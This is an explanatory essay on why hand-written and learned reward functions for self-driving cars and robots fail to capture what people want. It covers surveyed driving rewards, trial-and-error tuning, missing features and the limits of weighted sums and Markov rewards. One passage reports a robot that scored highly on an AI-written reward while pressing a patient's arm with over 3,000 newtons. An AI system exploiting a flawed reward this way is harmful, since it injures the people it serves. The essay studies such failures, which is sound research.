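| Intersection with clear views | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 km |

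The paper's appendix lists the crash return in the last row as −515.71, but the reward it describes gives a return of about −2,342. Only the second value is consistent with the published result of 1.02 km.

To estimate the collision rate of a drunk teenage driver, Knox and colleagues multiplied the rate of police-reported collisions among US drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of how much alcohol above the legal limit raises the risk. None of the nine rewards required a car to be safer than this driver. Even the strictest favoured driving at about 1 km per collision, 2,000 times the drunk teenager's collision rate, which implies that the teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision. To require 2,000 km per collision in the example with the 10 km route, the designer would have to change the crash return from −20 to about −1,995.

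These comparisons are rough because police reports miss many minor collisions, Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and route lengths, and one of the seven rewards that failed the parking test came from a racing video game, where real-world safety does not apply. But a 2,000-fold gap is far larger than these problems could plausibly explain, and the CARLA result holds for any route longer than a few metres.

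### Rewards as training tools

One defense of these rewards is that they were meant to get a car to learn, not to state what people want. A realistic penalty for crashing can stop a beginner from learning at all. Suppose the car in the example above completes nine trips out of ten. With a crash return of −20, its average trip earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so it keeps driving and improves. With a crash return of −1,995, the average is about −190, and the car does best by never moving.

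Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves. Their answer also shows why a single formula cannot easily both help a car learn and represent people's dislike of crashes. The penalty that helps it learn depends on how well it currently drives, which has no bearing on how much people dislike crashes.

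The objection is largely right about what the researchers intended. In most of the eight closely studied papers with shaping, the researchers judged their trained cars by measures other than return, which suggests that they did not treat the reward as the final standard of good driving. So the survey is weak evidence that experts cannot write down what people want, because few of these experts seem to have tried. It is better evidence that this literature contains no ready-made formula for what people want.

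### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight started with a linear reward, trained a car, looked at what it did, and changed the weights or features until they were satisfied. A reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm, training time and roads that the team used.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found the same habit outside driving. Of the 24 reinforcement learning experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with training in the field, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants chose just four numbers,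 one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise was correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout of the grid. One of these failed rewards gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. This is an understandable ranking of the four conditions, but rewards add up over time, so the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking, which gives it 0.3 at every step. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose numbers by judging how good each condition was in itself, which they identify as the main cause of such errors.

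Many participants also fitted their rewards to one algorithm. Twenty-two had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The sessions lasted only an hour. A research team with months to spend might catch more of its mistakes, but it would also face a much harder task than choosing four numbers.

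### Wrong weights or a wrong form

The reward family in the grid world contained a correct reward, but the participants chose the wrong numbers and missed it. The most striking results for driving also come from wrong numbers. Raising the weight on collision damage in the CARLA reward from 0.00002 to anything above 501 would make the crash score lower than staying parked, without changing the formula. Failing the crash test therefore does not show that a weighted sum is the wrong form for driving.

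The reward for intersections counts only time, collisions and arrival, so no choice of weights can make the car brake early enough to reassure a passenger. The halfway taxi and the trip that must be both complete and free of collisions show that even an important feature may not fit a plain sum. These cases support the premises that many features matter and that designers cannot easily list or combine them. Knox and colleagues also found no research on how to measure whether a reward matches people's interests, which is consistent with the premise that no test can certify that a reward has the right form.

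The survey excluded rewards learned from data, so it cannot show whether they have the same faults. A learner that fits weights to human driving might avoid setting collision penalties far too low, since people try hard not to crash. But if it only fits weights to a designer's list of features, it would still miss any feature the designer left out, as Knox and colleagues note of traditional methods. Expressive models such as neural networks might avoid that problem. The comparison with a parked car can still expose a bad reward, whichever method produced it.

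### Weighted sums in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) described linear combinations as common but a simplification, because drivers' objectives change with circumstances. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticised driving rewards for how they aggregate objectives and for ignoring context. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) still describes a weighted linear combination as typical.

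Many individual papers still reward the same habits. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up progress, speed, a penalty for leaving the lane centre, and a final reward or penalty. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) also penalises distance from the lane centre, although its purpose is to adapt to individual preferences. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a sum of nine terms and compares two versions of it. The complex version includes small weights for staying centred and aligned with the lane, while the simple one counts only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road.

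Some designs add structure around the sum. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) puts events that end a drive, such as collisions and arrival, above everything else, and uses a weighted sum of the remaining terms only when none of these events occurs. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) passes most of its measurements through a curve before weighting them:

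r(x) = 2 × 0.5^(|x|/x̄) − 1

The value is 1 when x is zero, 0 when x reaches the designers' limit x̄, and close to −1 when x is far beyond it. The total reward is linear in the weights but not in the original measurements. The designers set the weights according to their priorities, with two-thirds of the non-terminal weight on keeping a safe distance.

In *Driving is a Game* (2025), changing the weights of a planner's reward had only a minor effect on a driving benchmark, while removing whole terms clearly hurt performance. If this holds more widely, choosing the terms matters more than tuning their weights. But somebody also chose the formula for the benchmark score, so the result does not show that passengers would be indifferent to the weights.

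Researchers have also begun using AI models to write rewards. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) uses them for driving because the true reward is hard to obtain, and judges the results by how often the car succeeds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested several such systems on simulated robots. Most of the rewards these systems wrote were weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjusted the coefficients. High scores did not guarantee good behaviour. In one task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

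## When the learner lacks a feature the person cares about

When a designer's list of features omits something drivers care about, the drivers' behaviour still reflects it, and the learner has to fit that behaviour using only the listed features. The reward it learns depends on which of those features changed together with the missing one in the demonstrations.

### Matching the person on the listed features

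Take the noisy-rational model with a linear reward and β fixed at 1. The log-probability of a demonstrated trajectory ξ is

log P(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) − log Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · Φ(ξ′))

Fitting means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. A small increase in the weight wᵢ raises the first term in proportion to Φᵢ(ξ), the trajectory's total for feature i. It also raises log Z in proportion to the average total that the model predicts. Averaged over the demonstrations, the slope of the log-probability is therefore

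slope for wᵢ = (average Φᵢ in the demonstrations) − (average Φᵢ under the model)

Ziebart and colleagues derive this slope and adjust the weights until it is zero for every feature, at which point the model's trajectories have the same average feature totals as the person's. A missing feature has no weight to adjust, so nothing in the fit makes the model match the person on it. Their taxi model, for example, has no stress feature. If drivers avoided a stressful junction where they would have to turn left, the fit could only represent this as a lower reward for left turns or for the kind of road leading to the junction.

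A short calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose there is one listed feature with total Φ and true weight w, and one missing feature with total Ψ and true weight v. The missing feature shifts the person's average Φ by about v · Cov(Φ, Ψ), where the covariance measures how far the two totals rise and fall together across the available trajectories. Changing the fitted weight by δ shifts the model's average Φ by about δ · Var(Φ). Since the fit makes the two averages equal, for small v the fitted weight is

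ŵ ≈ w + v · Cov(Φ, Ψ) / Var(Φ)

If the missing feature is unrelated to a listed one, leaving it out hardly affects the listed feature's fitted weight. If the two rise together, the listed feature takes on some or all of the missing feature's weight. If one rises as the other falls, the fitted weight can have the wrong sign. Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias when it occurs in ordinary regression.

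### A laptop and a body on the same route

Suppose the robot arm with the cup can take route A or route B. A laptop stands beside route A, and the person sits there too. The person doesn't care about the laptop but wants the cup kept away from their body, and guides the arm along route B nine times in ten. The learner has a single feature, closeness to the laptop, which is 1 on route A and 0 on route B. If w is the cost of passing the laptop, the model gives

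P(B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ)

This equals 0.9 when w = ln 9, or about 2.2. The fit is perfect, although the person's true laptop weight is zero.

If the person keeps making the same choice nine times in ten, the standard error of the estimate of w after N choices is 1/√(N × 0.9 × 0.1), which is about 1.05 after 10 choices and 0.105 after 1,000. The 95% interval for w shrinks from roughly 0.1–4.3 to 2.0–2.4.

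Now someone moves the laptop beside route B, and the person stays where they were. They would still choose route B nine times in ten, but the learner predicts route A. After 10 choices, its interval for w implies a probability of route A between 53% and 99%. After 1,000 choices, that range narrows to 88% to 92%, but the true probability is 10%. The additional data make the learner's estimate more precise without correcting the error. A robot that plans with this reward carries the cup past the person's body every time.

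The table compares the person with the learner in five arrangements of the same kitchen.

| Laptop | Person | Person takes B | Learner predicts B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside A | Beside A | 90% | 90% |
| Beside B | Beside A | 90% | 10% |
| Elsewhere | Beside A | 90% | 50% |
| Beside A | Elsewhere | 50% | 90% |
| Beside A | Beside B | 10% | 90% |

The demonstrations included only the first arrangement, which is also the only one the learner gets right. Testing the learner on more choices from that arrangement would reveal no errors.

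Suppose the learner also had a feature for closeness to the body. The same 1,000 choices would not show whether the person was avoiding the laptop or the body, because any two weights that add up to 2.2 fit equally well. But the learner's uncertainty about each weight would stay wide however many choices it saw, and a designer could respond by moving the laptop and asking for another demonstration. Without the body feature, the designer would not see this ambiguity, because the learner could explain the choices only by the laptop.

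### More data and the nearest wrong reward

The model fitted the demonstrations perfectly in that example because the laptop and the person never moved. When they do move, usually no reward in a misspecified family fits all the choices, and it is less obvious which reward the learner will estimate.

Let P* be the person's actual distribution over trajectories and P_w the model's distribution under weights w. As the number of demonstrations grows, the average log-probability that the model gives them approaches

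Σ P*(ξ) log P_w(ξ) = Σ P*(ξ) log P*(ξ) − D(P* ‖ P_w)

where D(P* ‖ P_w) = Σ P*(ξ) log [P*(ξ) / P_w(ξ)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model's predictions match the person's behaviour. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The first term on the right does not depend on w, so the most probable weights are those with the smallest divergence. If no weights reach zero, the estimate settles on the nearest wrong reward, and its standard error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

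A learner that keeps a probability for every candidate reward also converges on the one whose predictions diverge least from the person's choices. If one reward's divergence is smaller than another's by d, the odds in its favour grow roughly like e^(Nd), where N is the number of choices observed. These standard results for misspecified statistical models assume that the choices are independent, that the mix of situations stays the same, and that one reward is closer than all the others.

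The "nearest" reward is the one whose predicted behaviour is closest to the person's in the demonstrated situations. It may still be far from what the person wants, and which reward is nearest depends on the mix of situations. Suppose the laptop is always beside route A, but the person is sometimes out of the room and then picks each route half the time. The learner has no feature for the person, so it fits one laptop weight to the overall rate at which each route is chosen.

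| Demonstrations with the person beside A | Overall rate of B | Fitted laptop weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 86% | 1.82 |

The person has the same preferences in all three rows, including a laptop weight of zero. The fitted weight mostly reflects how often they were sitting there. In the middle row, the learner predicts a 70% chance of route B in every demonstration, although the true chance is always either 90% or 50%.

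Contrary evidence corrects the estimate slowly and only partly. The learner described earlier saw 1,000 choices with the laptop beside route A and the person always present. If every later demonstration has the laptop beside route B, the laptop weight gradually falls, reaching zero after another 1,000 choices. The learner is then indifferent between the routes, and a robot that chooses at random will still pass the person's body half the time. No other laptop weight fits the combined choices better, because the person's preference concerns something other than the laptop. The poor fit is at least visible in the data, and some methods look for it by estimating how reliable the person's choices appear to be.

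### When only the zero reward is left

A missing feature has a different effect on methods that require the demonstrations to be exactly optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, study the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal. If the reward must also be linear in a given list of features, this set can shrink to only the reward that is zero everywhere.

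One of their examples has two situations and two actions, and the expert takes the first action in both. In the first situation, the only feature is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the other. In the second, these values are swapped. The first choice requires the feature's weight w to satisfy w ≥ 0 and the second requires w ≤ 0, so w must be zero. The kitchen has the same structure if the laptop moves between the routes while a perfectly reliable person always sits beside route A and picks route B. With only the laptop feature, only the zero reward fits these choices. With the body feature added, many rewards fit, namely those in which the penalty for passing the body is at least as large as the penalty for passing the laptop and the two penalties add up to at least zero.

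In one-step tasks like these, a set of weights is feasible if it scores the expert's action at least as high as every alternative in each situation the expert meets. In longer tasks, the score includes future rewards. Lazzati and colleagues claim that only the zero reward is feasible whenever no single hyperplane separates the features of all the expert's actions from those of all the rejected actions. That test is too strict. Suppose the expert picks an action with feature value 1 over one with value 0, and in another situation picks 3 over 2. A weight of 1 gives the expert's action the higher score both times, although no threshold separates 1 and 3 from 0 and 2.

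The expert's action in a single state can also change the feasible set sharply. In one proof, an expert takes the same action in every state, and every non-negative weight is feasible. If the expert acts differently in one state, only a weight of zero is feasible. Learning the feasible set accurately can therefore require watching the expert in a number of states proportional to the total, which is impractical for large problems. Such an exception has little effect on the noisy-rational model, which gives a weight of ln 999, or about 6.9, when one choice in 1,000 is contrary.

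A zero reward is less dangerous than a confident wrong one in one respect, since a designer can see at once that it favors no option. But it doesn't reveal the cause. The person who picked route B nine times in ten would also produce a zero reward, even if the learner had the body feature. A learner that assumes people always act optimally concludes that anyone who uses both routes finds them equally good, so it treats an occasional slip and a missing feature alike.

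To soften the requirement, Lazzati and colleagues measure how much return the expert gives up under a candidate reward:

gap(r) = (best possible return under r) − (expert's return under r)

They illustrate this with an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad soup, which she values at 1, 0.99 and −1. She eats the muffin. A candidate reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake has a gap of 0.01. One that values the soup at 1 and the other two at −1 has a gap of 2. The user accepts rewards whose gap is below a chosen threshold.

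This handles slips well, but it can also readmit a wrong explanation. If the laptop is beside route B on only one day in 100, a laptop weight of w has an average gap of w/100, so a substantial weight can pass even a strict threshold. A small gap is also weak evidence about the options the expert never took. In the food example, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup has a gap of only 0.01, although the expert hates the soup.

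### Adding features to models of driving

Researchers can use recordings of real traffic to test whether missing features matter outside invented kitchen examples. They can fit a reward to the same manoeuvres with and without an extra feature, then compare how well each version reproduces manoeuvres not used in the fit.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, did this for courtesy. Their feature measures how much a car's behaviour raises another driver's cost above what it would have been otherwise:

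courtesy cost = max(0, other driver's cost − their cost in the alternative)

The alternative used to judge courtesy could be that the car is absent, that it does everything possible to help, or that it carries on as it was. In a simulation where a person wants to turn right as a robot car approaches from the left, the robot car yields under the first two alternatives and goes ahead under the third. Naming the missing consideration is therefore only part of specifying it, since "courtesy" can stand for several different features.

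Sun and colleagues selected 153 left-lane changes from recordings of Interstate 80 in California. They used 100 to fit the weights and the other 53 for testing. Their baseline cost covers deviation from the speed limit, jerk, steering rate, distance to the target lane and closeness to surrounding cars. Adding courtesy to this cost brought the planned trajectories closer to the human ones on the test set. The researchers show this gain in a plot but do not quantify it in the text.

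With the weight on distance to the target lane fixed at 1, adding courtesy to the cost reduced the speed weight from 20,800 to 196 and raised the jerk weight from 580 to 67,000. The jerk weight went from about 1/36 of the speed weight to about 340 times it. We would expect a change like this if the listed features had been standing in for courtesy, but Sun and colleagues give no standard errors, so the recordings may just determine these weights poorly. Either way, a designer who read the first set of weights as a description of what drivers want could have been badly misled.

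In *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig tested whether drivers keep more distance from cars that behave erratically. They ran an existing prediction model on each neighbouring car and used the model's recent error to measure how unpredictable the car was. Their baseline has five features: position relative to the target lane, speed relative to traffic, turning rate, and two measures of collision risk, one for the cars ahead and one for the car behind. They then added two versions of the collision features that grow when the neighbouring car is unpredictable.

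The recordings, divided into seven datasets, came from two American highways and from highways in Germany. The average distance between planned and human trajectories fell in all seven test sets, by between 1.05% and 13.92%. Samavi and colleagues report a weighted average reduction of 5.86%. Across the 163 test trajectories, the distance fell from about 4.4 metres to about 4.1, so most of the error remained.

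Samavi and colleagues acknowledge that almost any extra feature might improve the fit. This concern applies most to the data used for fitting, and an irrelevant feature would be unlikely to help on all seven test sets. The new features also differ from the old collision features only when a neighbouring car's behaviour is not fully predictable. Still, they could be a proxy for something else that drivers notice about erratic cars. They also caused new mistakes. In one recording, the car in front sped up and pulled away, but the planned car hung back because it treated the acceleration as unpredictable.

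Both studies found a relevant feature that a reasonable list had left out. Samavi and colleagues modelled their analysis on the courtesy study, but their baseline contains no courtesy term. The results therefore don't show whether unpredictability would still help if the baseline included courtesy, or whether the two features partly measure the same caution.

Repeated additions like these are good evidence that the earlier lists were incomplete, but much weaker evidence that no list could be complete. Researchers tend to publish the features that help, and each addition may leave less to find. Testing the stronger claim would require adding features one after another to a common baseline and checking whether the gains on new data shrink toward zero. These two studies can't show this because they use different baselines and measures of fit.

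Even a complete list of features for predicting how people drive might not be the right list for a self-driving car. Sun and colleagues warn that a model of human drivers learned through inverse reinforcement learning may not be what people want a car to optimise.

Evidence from city driving gives some support to the view that a short list of features is enough. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) learned a linear cost from 10,564 examples and tested it on 2,246 others. The cost used seven features: speed, three measures of comfort, distance ahead, distance to the side, and collisions. For each scene, a planner generated about 10 to 30 possible trajectories, and the learned cost ranked them. The trajectory closest to the human's was among the top three 69.88% of the time.

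The planner still made some errors when Huang and colleagues gave it the true future movements of all other vehicles. They attribute these errors partly to the coarse set of candidate trajectories and partly to the linear cost, which cannot fully capture how a driver evaluates a situation. But they also trained a neural network to score the trajectories directly, without the seven features, and it reached only 68.61%. If the seven features had left out something important that the network could compute from the trajectories, the network should have done better. However, the network may have had too little data to learn such a feature, and neither model could use a consideration that the recorded positions do not reveal, such as a passenger's fear.

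### How large an omission a guarantee can tolerate

Abbeel and Ng give a bound for nearly linear rewards that addresses worries about incomplete feature lists, because it means a small omission can cause only a small loss. They don't give the constant where they state the bound, but it is easy to derive. Let ε_max be the largest part of the reward that the features miss in any state.

Once the learner matches the expert's feature totals, their returns can differ only through the omitted part. In the worst case, the expert gains ε_max at every step and the learner loses it at every step. The loss is then at most

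2 ε_max (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2 ε_max / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 ε_max. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100. An omission that changes the reward by at most 0.01 per step can therefore lower the return by at most 2, or 1% of the range. An omission that changes it by up to 0.5 per step could lower the return by as much as 100, half the range, so the guarantee rules out very little.

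The bound depends on the largest omission, however rarely it occurs. A single state in which a child runs into the road can make ε_max very large, even if neither the expert nor the learner reaches it. To rely on the bound, a designer also has to estimate the size of something missing from the feature list. This is sometimes possible. When a separate planner already rules out collisions, as in the study of personal driving styles by Menner and colleagues, the omitted part is probably limited to comfort.

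The guarantee also covers only the setting in which the expert gave the demonstrations. With the laptop and the person both beside route A, a learner that matches the person's laptop total also matches their body total, so it loses nothing. Once the laptop has moved, the learner has no demonstrated totals to match and must rely on the learned weight. The bound does not cover how well that weight will work.

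Abbeel and Ng also suggest a safeguard that doesn't depend on the feature list. Their algorithm produces several policies, at least one of which does nearly as well as the expert if the true reward is linear, and the designer can test them and pick an acceptable one. With k features, the designer needs to examine at most k + 1 policies. Someone watching the robot arm can reject a policy that swings the cup past their face, even if the robot cannot measure the distance. Testing reveals only omissions that cause visible trouble, so it would reveal this one only if the person were sitting in the kitchen during the test.

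### Optimising an incomplete reward

A robot that has learned a reward usually searches for the behaviour that scores highest, which may be far from anything the person demonstrated. Suppose the laptop and the person are now 100 cm apart, and the cup passes between them at a distance of x cm from the laptop. This time the person cares about both distances, and each extra centimetre matters less than the one before:

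U(x) = √x + √(100 − x)

The learned reward contains only the first term.

| Distance from laptop | Learned reward | What the person wants, U |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 cm | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 cm | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 cm | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Moving the cup away from the laptop helps the person until the cup reaches the middle. Moving it farther makes things worse, and beyond 90 cm the person is worse off than at the start. But the learned reward keeps rising until the cup touches the person. A planner that could only find paths up to 50 cm from the laptop would serve the person better than one that found the optimum of the learned reward.

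This harm depends on three assumptions. Moving the cup away from the laptop has to bring it closer to the person. If the person stood next to the laptop, moving the cup away from one would move it away from both. The person also has to value balance between the two distances. If U were x + (100 − x), it would be 100 everywhere and the robot could do no damage. Finally, the learned reward has to keep rising with distance. The laptop penalty in the original cup example is zero beyond a radius r, so with r at 30 cm the robot gains nothing by going further and chooses the rest of its path for efficiency. A designer can therefore limit the damage from unknown omissions by using features that level off, although the most efficient path may still run close to the person.

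Sun and colleagues describe a similar problem in driving. Older planners predicted what other drivers would do and stayed out of their way, so a cost function that counted only the car's own safety and progress did little harm. Newer planners account for other drivers' reactions and can exploit them by cutting in and forcing someone else to brake. Sun and colleagues argue that as planners improve, the cost function has to capture more of what people want.

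The courtesy term can fail in the same way. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the robot car's lane, and the car must briefly enter an oncoming human driver's lane to get past. The robot car's cost function includes courtesy to that driver but not to the car behind. With a high enough courtesy weight, the robot car reverses to block the car behind, holds it there until the oncoming driver has passed, and only then goes around the obstacle.

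## When the features are right but the form is wrong

Even if a designer has found every feature that people care about in a task, a weighted sum of those features may not rank the options correctly. Whether it does depends on a property of people's preferences that economists identified decades before inverse reward learning existed.

### When preferences add up

An option with features x₁ to xₙ has an additive value if the sum

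V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

ranks the options as the person does. Each vᵢ converts one feature into a value and can be any curve. The linear reward is the special case in which the designer already knows the shape of every curve and only the weights are open.

The property is preferential independence: if two options have the same values on some features, changing those shared values does not change how the person ranks the options. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, under a technical continuity condition, consistent preferences over three or more relevant features have an additive value exactly when this holds for every choice of shared features. *Separability*, a textbook chapter that explains the theorem, adds that two features need a different condition. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) applied this kind of analysis to practical decisions in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting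 Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*.

Checking the features one at a time is not enough to show that the reward has the right form. Other things being equal, a passenger may always prefer shorter trips and smoother rides. But they may prefer a quick, rough trip to a slow, smooth one on the way to a hospital, and the reverse on a Sunday outing. An additive reward can't represent both preferences. The two trips on a given day are equally urgent, so the urgency term cancels when they are compared, and the reward has to rank them the same way on both days.

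When the condition does hold, learning a value function takes much less data. As *Separability* points out, someone with ten yes/no concerns may face 1,024 combinations of them. A general value function needs a number for each combination, while an additive one needs only ten numbers if the combination with none of the ten concerns counts as zero.

A robot that maximises expected return also has to rank gambles, which makes additivity more demanding. Compare two coin tosses. One gives either a quick, smooth trip or a slow, rough one. The other gives either a quick, rough trip or a slow, smooth one. Each feature value has the same probability in both tosses, so an additive reward gives them the same expected return. But a passenger who particularly dislikes trips that are both slow and rough will prefer the second. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* defines independence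 through indifference between pairs of gambles like these because that indifference guarantees an additive utility, which preferences over riskless outcomes alone do not.

### Speed beside pedestrians

Suppose a driver choosing between 50 and 20 km/h picks 50 nine times in ten on an empty road and 20 nine times in ten beside pedestrians. The learner measures both speed and the presence of pedestrians. In a linear reward, the pedestrian term is the same for both speeds, so it cancels when they are compared. The empty-road choices then require a positive weight on speed, while the choices beside pedestrians require a negative one. Replacing the linear speed term with a curve does not help, because the curve would have to be both higher and lower at 50 than at 20.

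As with a missing feature, the fitted weight depends on the mix of demonstrations. If 80% of the demonstrations come from empty roads, the driver went fast in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of them, and the fitted model predicts that rate everywhere. A car that maximises this reward always drives at 50, even past pedestrians.

A product term repairs this case. Let s be 1 for the higher speed and 0 for the lower, and let p be 1 beside pedestrians and 0 otherwise:

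R = a·s − b·s·p

The advantage of going fast is now a − b·p. With a = 2.2 and b = 4.4, the model predicts the driver's choices correctly in both places. The reward is still linear in its weights, so the usual fitting methods work once the designer adds s·p to the feature list.

The product of speed and p is itself an assumption about form. If p counts pedestrians, the odds of driving slowly are 9 to 1 beside one pedestrian and 729 to 1 beside two, whether or not the driver's caution grows that quickly. Now suppose the driver goes fast past pedestrians when a barrier separates the road from the pavement, but the barrier makes no difference on an empty road. A product of speed and barrier would change the driver's preference for speed on empty roads too, so the designer needs a product of speed, pedestrians and barrier.

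With 20 features, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets. If all the features are yes/no facts, a weight for every subset can express any reward that depends on them, but this is equivalent to the table with one entry per situation. In Abbeel and Ng's theorem, adding all the pairs multiplies the sufficient number of demonstrations by more than ten, and adding all the subsets by more than 50,000.

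Most of those products probably have no effect on what people want, and a designer who knows which ones matter can add only those. Neural rewards and Gaussian-process rewards, which estimate the reward of a situation from the rewards of similar situations, can represent interactions that nobody listed, but learning those interactions also requires evidence about them.

One objection is that failures like this come from badly chosen features. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, give the example of a gourmet who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish. They report that many decision analysts blame such cases on poor structuring and would replace "wine" and "dish" with features that people value for their own sake, such as how well the two go together. An engineer modeling driving could likewise replace speed and pedestrians with travel time and danger,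 of which drivers always prefer less.

This is good advice, and the designer can base a formula for danger partly on physics. But that formula now has to specify how speed, distance and barriers combine, so the designer has moved the interaction from the reward into a feature. A feature list can therefore contain all the relevant information even when preferences can't be expressed by adding up each feature's separate contribution.

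### Thresholds and strict priorities

A threshold in one feature is easy to include if the designer knows where it is. The laptop penalty in the cup example is zero outside a certain radius, and a braking penalty could similarly be zero below a comfortable limit. A threshold that determines whether another feature counts is harder to include.

Suppose a passenger wants a route to score at least 8 for safety. Among routes that fall short, they prefer the safest, and among routes that pass, the most comfortable. A weighted sum w₁ · safety + w₂ · comfort would have to satisfy all three rows of this table.

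| Preferred route (safety, comfort) | Rejected route | Reason | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | (5, 3) | Both fall short and the preferred one is safer | w₁ > 2w₂ |
| (8, 3) | (10, 2) | Both pass and the preferred one is more comfortable | w₂ > 2w₁ |
| (8, 3) | (6, 1) | Only the preferred one passes | w₁ + w₂ > 0 |

Adding the first two requirements gives w₁ + w₂ > 2(w₁ + w₂), which is possible only if w₁ + w₂ is negative, so no weights work. Curves would not help either, because comfort determines the choice between two equally safe routes but has no effect on the choice between two equally unsafe ones.

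"Safety before comfort" can also mean a strict priority, in which any gain in safety outweighs any amount of comfort. A large weight on safety can reproduce this priority if safety comes in steps. For example, if comfort runs from 0 to 10 and the collision probabilities of any two routes differ by at least one in a million, a weight above 10 million on that probability is enough. If the probability can vary continuously, no weight is large enough. No single score of any kind can represent a strict priority between two continuous measures, because each level of safety would need its own interval of scores to rank its options by comfort, and the number line cannot contain uncountably many separate intervals.

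Few people can hold this priority literally, since a driver who did would never leave home just to be more comfortable. Requiring a minimum standard of safety is a more realistic preference, and the weighted sum cannot represent even this.

### Preferences about sequences

The return of a Markov reward is a sum over time, just as an additive value is a sum over features. Preferences therefore need the same kind of independence between moments, unless the current state records what happened earlier. Ordinary tastes can violate this independence. *Separability* describes someone who enjoys a glass of wine now and then but not every day, so the value of wine tonight depends on whether they had it last night. For someone who wants variety at dinner, the value of a dish likewise depends on what they ate on earlier nights.

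Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. They considered three ways in which a person might specify a task:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** The reward must make every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
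- **An ordering of policies.** The person may rank some policies as great, some as good and some as bad, and leave others unranked. The expected returns must agree with the ranking.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** This can include how the agent reaches a goal, such as reaching it safely within a time limit, and the returns must again agree.

For each of the three, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no suitable Markov reward. One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. A robot that lays a table can face the same problem if its state records only where it is standing. It stops to the left of the plate and then to the right, putting down a fork or a knife each time. The owner wants one of each and does not mind which side they are on.

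Write f_L for the reward for a fork on the left, k_R for a knife on the right, and so on, with any discount included in the numbers. The four returns are:

| Result | Return | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Fork left, knife right | f_L + k_R | Yes |
| Knife left, fork right | k_L + f_R | Yes |
| Two forks | f_L + f_R | No |
| Two knives | k_L + k_R | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to f_L + k_L + f_R + k_R, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of the four rewards can therefore make both acceptable returns higher than both unacceptable ones. If the two acceptable returns tie for the highest, all four must be equal.

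A learner with this state would learn badly from a perfectly consistent owner. If the owner puts the fork on the left in half the demonstrations and on the right in the rest, each side has a fork half the time. The noisy-rational model then gives each of the four results a 25% probability, so half of the tables it predicts are wrong.

A designer could avoid the problem by rewarding only one arrangement, fork left and knife right. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. But rewarding one arrangement fails if someone else has already put a knife on the left, because the robot still earns its reward for a knife on the right and adds a second one.

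Abel and colleagues also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. They tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the policies in a set became less alike. Random sets may not resemble what people want, so these results do not show what share of real tasks a Markov reward cannot express. The algorithms also need a complete model of the environment and an explicit task, which a learner working from demonstrations does not have.

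### Several objectives, risk and lost options

Skalse and Abate studied more specific kinds of task and required the reward to rank all policies correctly. They chose this strict standard because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too.

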